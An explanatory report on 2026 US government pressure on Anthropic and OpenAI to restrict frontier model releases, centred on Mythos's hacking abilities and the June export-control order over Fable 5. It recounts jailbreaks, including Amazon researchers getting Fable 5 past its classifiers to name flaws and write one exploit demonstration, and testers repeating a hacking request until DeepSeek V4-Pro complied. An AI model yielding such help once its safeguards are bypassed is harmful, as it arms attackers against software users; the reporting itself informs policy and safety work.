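# National security pressure on AI developers to restrict release of frontier models

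## What does it mean to restrict the release of an AI model for national security?

A government restricts the release of an AI model for national security when it gets the company that built the model to keep it from some or all outside users, because officials fear what those users could do with it. These restrictions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them. The American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appear most often below.

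For years AI companies chose their own users, but in 2026 the US government began to intervene. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Over the next five months, the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, ordered the company to keep two models from all foreigners, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model, and asked both companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American agencies had examined them.

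### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so what a release gives away depends on where the weights end up.

Under internal-only use, only the company's own staff can use the model, which they may do to write code or conduct research. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers use the model over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. Every request passes through the provider, which can check who the customer is, refuse some requests, close an account or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in June 2026 to comply with the government's order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

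An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot see what they do with them, stop them from training away the safeguards, or get the copies back. A government could order the developer to stop offering the download, but people would keep the copies they already had. Open-weight release therefore cannot be undone, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Hosted access can still have lasting effects. A customer who used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline, and a competitor may have collected enough answers for distillation, which means training another model on them to copy some of the original's abilities.

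The American review of new models leaves out open ones, even though their release cannot be reversed. The process that the White House discussed with technology companies in August 2026 applies only to "closed" models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Open models trail closed ones, but not by much. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

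### Degrees of withholding

Withholding means keeping a finished model from some or all outside users, for a time or indefinitely. It comes in degrees, here roughly from the mildest to the strictest:

- Delay: users get the model, but later than they otherwise would. The request about British testers is an example. As Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), it was to last until the US government had tested the models.
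- Staged release: the company opens the model to a few users and then to wider groups. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026. The government approved access customer by customer, and OpenAI hoped to open the model widely within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).
- Exclusion of foreigners: citizens may use the model and others may not. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered every location outside the United States and also foreign persons inside it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country.
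- Trusted partners only: the company picks organisations that may use the model, and the public gets nothing. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and organisations so that they could study its cyber abilities and strengthen their defences, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described.
- Government only: state agencies have the model and nobody else outside the company does. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days with certain models before any other partner receives them.
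- Internal-only use: no outsider uses the model, except perhaps to test it. In May 2026 the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, named neither the models nor the reasons. A company may hold a model back because it is expensive to run or not yet ready to sell.

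Real cases often combine several degrees of restriction. Anthropic offered a later model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations, which both limited it to a partner list and excluded foreigners. If the later stages of a staged release never come, it becomes in effect a release to trusted partners only, and a company cannot always add partners when it wants to. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to the Mythos list, for a total of roughly 120 organisations, the administration objected, citing computing capacity as well as security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

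### The government bodies

The Commerce Department holds the legal power that has mattered most so far. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers American export rules and can require a company to get a licence before sending covered items to foreigners. According to the bureau's guide, *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, the rules cover "commodities, software, and technology".

The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers and has no power of its own to block a release. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for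 Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is small for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was also growing closer to the White House, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there.

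CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. The classified work involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects secret government networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director designates "covered frontier models" for early review because of their cyber abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes that review voluntary and gives agencies no authority to require a licence for new models. It does not limit powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these, export controls, against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

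The White House, meaning the president's own staff, can direct all these agencies and also approach companies itself. Its Office of the National Cyber Director made the request about British testers. The White House also runs the voluntary review. It finalised the review's testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

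Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science department, tests leading models before release when developers agree. Unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models, Eastern Eye notes, and the institute says its tests are not safety certificates. Its access depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies, so a request from Washington could shut it out.

### Degrees of state pressure

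A company may withhold a model without any push from the state, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. When the state does push, the mildest means is a private request, which has no legal force and which the company can in principle refuse. OpenAI agreed to such a request over GPT-5.6, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that customer-by-customer approval was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic cut off access, so OpenAI may not have agreed out of fear of an order like Anthropic's, even though news of the request came less than two weeks after that order.

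A voluntary agreement puts cooperation in writing. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In September Trump and six AI companies signed a broader accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The testing agreements let officials examine a model before the public can use it, but the company still decides whether to release it.

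Procurement leverage comes from the government's position as a large customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Anthropic lost government business but could still sell to the public. The prospect of losing contracts can also push companies to comply with measures that are officially optional. TechTarget (2026) questioned whether the 30-day review is really voluntary, at least for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts.

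Once the government imposes a licence requirement, a developer cannot legally refuse to comply. Export control usually works through published rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, even on items that were not previously controlled. Chipmakers received such letters in 2022, before a general rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic appears to be the first use of this kind of power over access to a frontier model.

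A secrecy order would go further and forbid a company to disclose a model, or the research behind it, to anyone without permission. American law has long allowed such orders for some patent applications. Under direct state control, officials would decide who uses a model, or the state would own it. A programme called Gold Eagle, which the administration launched in the summer of 2026, may be a step towards such control. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, described a central government body that would have to approve each partner before a company could include it in a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House calls participation voluntary but CNBC's sources dispute that. The companies still own and run the models.

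A legally binding order can call for less withholding than a request does. A request limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, which left out most Americans. The binding letter to Anthropic, read literally, allowed every American customer to keep using the models, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying.

### Three different aims

"Security" can refer to at least three purposes that call for different measures, though officials and commentators tend to speak of them as one.

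One aim of restricting release is to prevent misuse by criminals, such as a gang that uses a model to break into hospital computers. It helps to check customers, build safeguards that resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), and delay release so that defenders can repair their systems. A customer's nationality matters little for this aim, since a criminal may well be a citizen.

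Another purpose of restricting release is to deny capability to rival states, above all China. Users' nationality therefore matters a great deal, and an open-weight release is the worst case because it makes the model available to everyone. Hosted access for a small business in Ohio is not a concern unless the business is a front for a rival state.

The remaining aim is to protect the developer's secrets, both the weights and the training methods, from theft. The weights of an internal-only model sit on the company's servers just as those of a publicly hosted model do, and a thief who gets into the servers can take either, so protecting them depends more on the company's security than on withholding the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence, energy and intelligence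 officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI technology. Distillation is a partial exception, because it lets a rival copy part of a model's ability through ordinary hosted access.

Executive Order 14409 treats some of these aims separately. It tells prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, and it separately makes protecting American intellectual property a policy. It doesn't ban foreign users. The June order to Anthropic mixed the aims. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of safeguards on cyber tasks. That is a concern about misuse, but the order excluded foreigners and would have let an American criminal with an account keep it. The request about British testers is even harder to classify. A senior official said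 the point was to secure American systems first, but also gave the reason "Because they're American companies", which is a claim about who is entitled to go first.

Whether a restriction makes sense depends on which of these aims it is supposed to serve, and on whether the danger is as great as officials believe. The law is also unsettled on whether export controls cover a model that foreigners only use over the internet, whether a government could classify a model as it classifies a weapon design, and how free a company really is to decline a "voluntary" review. Withholding a model may slow rival states, or it may only inconvenience allies and customers. There are serious security arguments both for spreading American models widely and for giving defenders the best ones first. The companies' own interests only sometimes match the government's. China, which controls its developers by other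 means, offers a comparison. Some forecasters expect the pressure for secrecy to grow sharply if AI systems come to do most AI research, which would change what a government gains and risks by keeping a model hidden.

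## Why do security officials want some models withheld?

On the first day of his second term, President Trump rescinded an order in which President Biden had asked AI developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance argued at a Paris summit that countries would win the future by building AI and not by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios recounts. But fifteen months into the term, the administration was preparing to vet new models.

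The Trump administration changed course because of what the new models could do to software. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) reports that officials and operators of critical infrastructure came to fear that someone could use one to exploit weaknesses across the economy before defenders knew about them. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April 2026 and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks complained that Amodei had got everyone worried, but granted that there was "some truth to it", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

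The two main arguments for withholding such models are about misuse and rivalry with China, and a person can accept either without accepting the other.

### The misuse argument

Most software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a system or crash it. The maker's remedy is a patch, a correction that users then have to install. The argument runs:

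1. The model finds flaws and builds working exploits faster than people can patch the flaws.
2. Some attackers will get past the safeguards that are supposed to stop them from using the model this way.
3. Attackers cannot get equally good help elsewhere.
4. So opening the model to everyone arms attackers before defenders are ready, and the developer should hold it back until they are.

Most of the evidence about speed comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested it. The testers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. Separate copies of the model examined different files, and another copy checked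 whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic passed them to the software's maintainers.

After several weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Specialists reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

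The larger improvement was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, built a working exploit from a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test used a stand-in for part of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's protections, so fewer of these exploits would have worked against an ordinary user. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models will acquire it too.

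Outside tests had similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In May, it repeated the simulation with a newer version of the model and added results for a simulated industrial network (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit.

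| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking puzzles | 73% solved | No model solved any before April 2025 |
| Company network, 32 steps (April) | 3 of 10 attempts completed | Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Same network, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Industrial network, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 | No earlier model completed it |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Attacker's own code run in 21 | 2, for the only other model to manage any |
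| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 157 exploited | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had initial access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

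Maintainers patch flaws much more slowly than AI models find them. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme through which selected organisations use the model for defence. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious and found that about 91% were real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

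Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 recent Windows patches. The model built eight complete exploits, at about $2,000 each, and would have finished all of them before a typical managed fleet of computers received the update. An attacker would still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

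Critics reply that Anthropic's numbers look more alarming than they are. Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. After nearly five months, the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 others. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while refusing to release details.

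These criticisms weaken the claims about finding flaws more than those about exploiting them. Anthropic says that its public models already find serious flaws almost everywhere it looks. The misuse argument depends more on exploits, which the academic benchmarks score automatically, without relying on Claude's opinion of how severe a flaw is. Garrity's figures are a separate problem for advocates of withholding, because if maintainers fix so few flaws in five months, most will still be open after a delay of a few months.

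Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. The best objection is that a company hosting a model can supplement refusals by monitoring customers and closing their accounts, so an attacker has to avoid detection until the work is done. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards and a phased launch for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, while judging that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The counterargument is that an attacker may need only one exploit and would still have it after the account was closed.

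The objection doesn't hold for open-weight models, because the developer can't stop misuse by closing a user's account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

### Marginal risk

The claim critics dispute most is that attackers cannot get equal help elsewhere. They ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If anyone can download a model that writes the same exploits, withholding a second one does not protect anyone.

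By this test, the case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public weakened within weeks. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that the British institute had found Mythos comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. In June the government's order cut off users' access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had pitched as safer. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. O'Brien reports that Stamos told reporters "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

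Defenders of restriction have a partial answer, which is that two equally capable models can differ greatly in how useful they are to criminals. Government tests of American closed models usually turn off the safeguards that the public versions have. Xiao and colleagues found that, with safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also turn Firefox patches into exploits, though at most two each, against eight for Mythos Preview. Also, if officials compare each new model only with the last one released, each increase in danger may look small even as the total grows a great deal.

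The marginal risk of releasing a model also shrinks with time, as open-weight models catch up. If they trail by the four to seven months that the British institute measured, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between early August and early November, although the institute warned that its estimate might not hold for so large a jump. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which fell well short of Mythos Preview. But by 30 September Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it is not a neutral judge, but the date fits the British estimate. On this evidence, the misuse argument could justify withholding Mythos Preview for roughly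 half a year. After that, the case for withholding it depends on what it can do that freely downloadable models still cannot.

It was also unclear in June 2026 what standard applied to these comparisons. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports regulating AI, objected that the administration was choosing who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Someone could agree with her and still believe the danger is real.

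### Biological and chemical weapons

The same reasoning applies to a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Defenders are even slower here, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. However, the evidence is weaker. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic considered whether the model would help people with basic scientific training produce known weapons, and whether it would help expert teams create new ones with effects far beyond those of COVID-19.

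Specialists compared the model's help with help from other sources and human experts. In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates worked through the same scenarios, and Anthropic assessed whether their plans were feasible. The company found that the model could save even experts substantial time on known weapons, and was unsure whether it crossed the company's threshold for that danger. It judged the risk of catastrophe with filters in place to be "very low but not negligible". It found the model too weak in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment for work on new weapons, and expected that risk to stay low even if everyone could use the model.

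Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities, so the biological findings did not cause the decision. The company added that its own safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

Sceptics can point out that a feasible plan is only part of making a weapon. The system card describes weapons production as prone to failure, with many steps at which a project can stall. Sceptics can also object that Anthropic measured the model's help against a baseline of the tools available in 2023. The result includes help that other public models already gave by 2026, so it overstates what this model adds. A fixed baseline does, however, show how much the danger has grown over several releases.

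### The rivalry argument

Criminals play no part in the other argument, which would apply even if every private user were honest:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. The lead has military value.
3. Each public release of a frontier model gives part of the lead away.
4. So the government should keep the most capable models out of China's reach, even if that means keeping them from the public.

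The administration has expressed parts of this reasoning at different times. Axios describes beating China in AI as an "existential priority" for the White House. Trump's June executive order states that "Advanced AI capabilities make our Nation stronger". US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models by distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

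Government tests support the claim that American models lead Chinese ones. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models exploited an average of 20 of 41 browser flaws to run an attacker's code, while Kimi K3 exploited none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models".

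A lead of a few months is significant at the present pace, even if it is shrinking. In February AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a rival four to seven months behind could reliably complete tasks about a third to a half as long.

The military value of the lead is harder to show. Armed forces presumably defend their most important systems better than a small company does, and the British tests do not show how well these models would do against such defences. Those who believe the lead has military value can answer that previously unknown flaws are what an attacker needs against a careful opponent, because no patch for them exists yet. They can add that Mythos Preview was still improving in the institute's simulations when it reached the testers' computing limit.

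Kimi K3 is mixed evidence for the claim that releases give the lead away. If Moonshot did copy from Anthropic, the copy still lacked the ability that worries officials most. But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model, and completed the simulated company attack once in ten attempts. A partial copy could still save a rival time, though the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from copying. Stamos thinks restriction is the greater danger to the lead, and called blocking Fable "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" for a government that wants to beat China.

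The rivalry argument also implies longer and broader restrictions than the misuse argument does. A restriction against misuse can lapse once defenders have patched their systems or an equally capable model is free to download. A restriction meant to preserve a lead would have to last as long as the lead did and cover every American frontier model, including those with no special hacking ability. The administration has not gone that far. The June executive order selects models for review based on their cyber abilities.

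## How did the US government force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, Anthropic released one new model in two versions: Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which was available only to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the versions differed in their safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems designed to detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had no such barrier against hacking requests, so a user who got around Fable's classifiers might reach abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public since April.

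Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed. Bug bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. The company thought that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. It also began keeping all customers' Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks.

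A person close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times before releasing Fable 5 and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another said the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

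### Amazon's warning

Amazon researchers set off the order by finding a way to make Fable 5 give information useful in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

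Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Some officials had wanted controls before they heard about any jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm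 when the government asked. According to the Post, the episode still damaged trust, so officials already doubted Anthropic's judgment about who should have access when they received Amazon's warning.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any other country or to any foreigner, wherever that person was, according to *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by NewsTimes. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

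The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. It did not explain why that risk called for a ban on every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. Lawyers dispute whether export law allows such a ban. The letter also gave Anthropic no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company inferred that the government was probably reacting to a jailbreak.

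The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

### Two accounts of the same day

The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, the presidential adviser, who posted on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes officials and a source close to the company who contradicts them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another motive.

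| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours on Friday asking the company to act | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, with no details of the threat |
| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Availability | Staff said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
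| What the jailbreak opened | The hacking abilities of Mythos | A few minor flaws that other public models also find |
| China | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos | The White House did not raise this in talks about the jailbreak |

The letter, its time of arrival and the shutdown are on record. Both sides also agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it had not done so when the letter came. Only the administration says that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The accounts of the 90-minute deadline and the government's approval of the launch come only from people close to Anthropic. The suspicion about China is the weakest of these claims, because Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access, how, or how the White House knew.

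The two accounts of Amodei's response may describe the same conversation. Nolan reports that Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Officials who thought they had proof of a serious danger could have taken that argument as a refusal, while Anthropic could truthfully say it had never declined to repair anything. Sacks denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. However, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

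Officials also disagreed about what would end the restriction, and only one of their conditions was within Anthropic's control. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

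### What the jailbreak showed

The most detailed description of Amazon's finding is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on 30 June after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. The researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities.

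Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Dawn reports that more than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

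The administration answered that no other model on the market matched Mythos, so none posed the same threat. That claim is about the underlying model and does not show that Amazon's technique reached its most dangerous abilities. The worry is still reasonable, because a more persistent attacker might get further with a prompt that gets past one barrier, and a weak first result does not establish the technique's limits.

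Anthropic replied that it had built in a margin for this by setting Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only low-risk work. It said Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests within this margin. However, a later Anthropic post on Fable's safeguards classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but lists developing exploits among the activities that the classifiers should block. By that standard, the single exploit demonstration looks like a real failure of the safeguards, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

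In the same post, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding belongs at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners that included Amazon, but only after the dispute. On 12 June, officials and developers had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

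The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but it does not show whether the same technique, with more effort, could have produced something worse.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks had written that the issue "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks to reduce friction, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

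The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

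The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if the government's main fear was misuse, since officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. It fits less well with the original ban on all foreigners, because a foreign engineer at an approved company could now use the more dangerous version, while an American member of the public could use neither.

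On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments in the letter: Anthropic would search for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for releasing its present and later models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to new models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose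 the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter does not define what would count as a breach or provide for a hearing or appeal.

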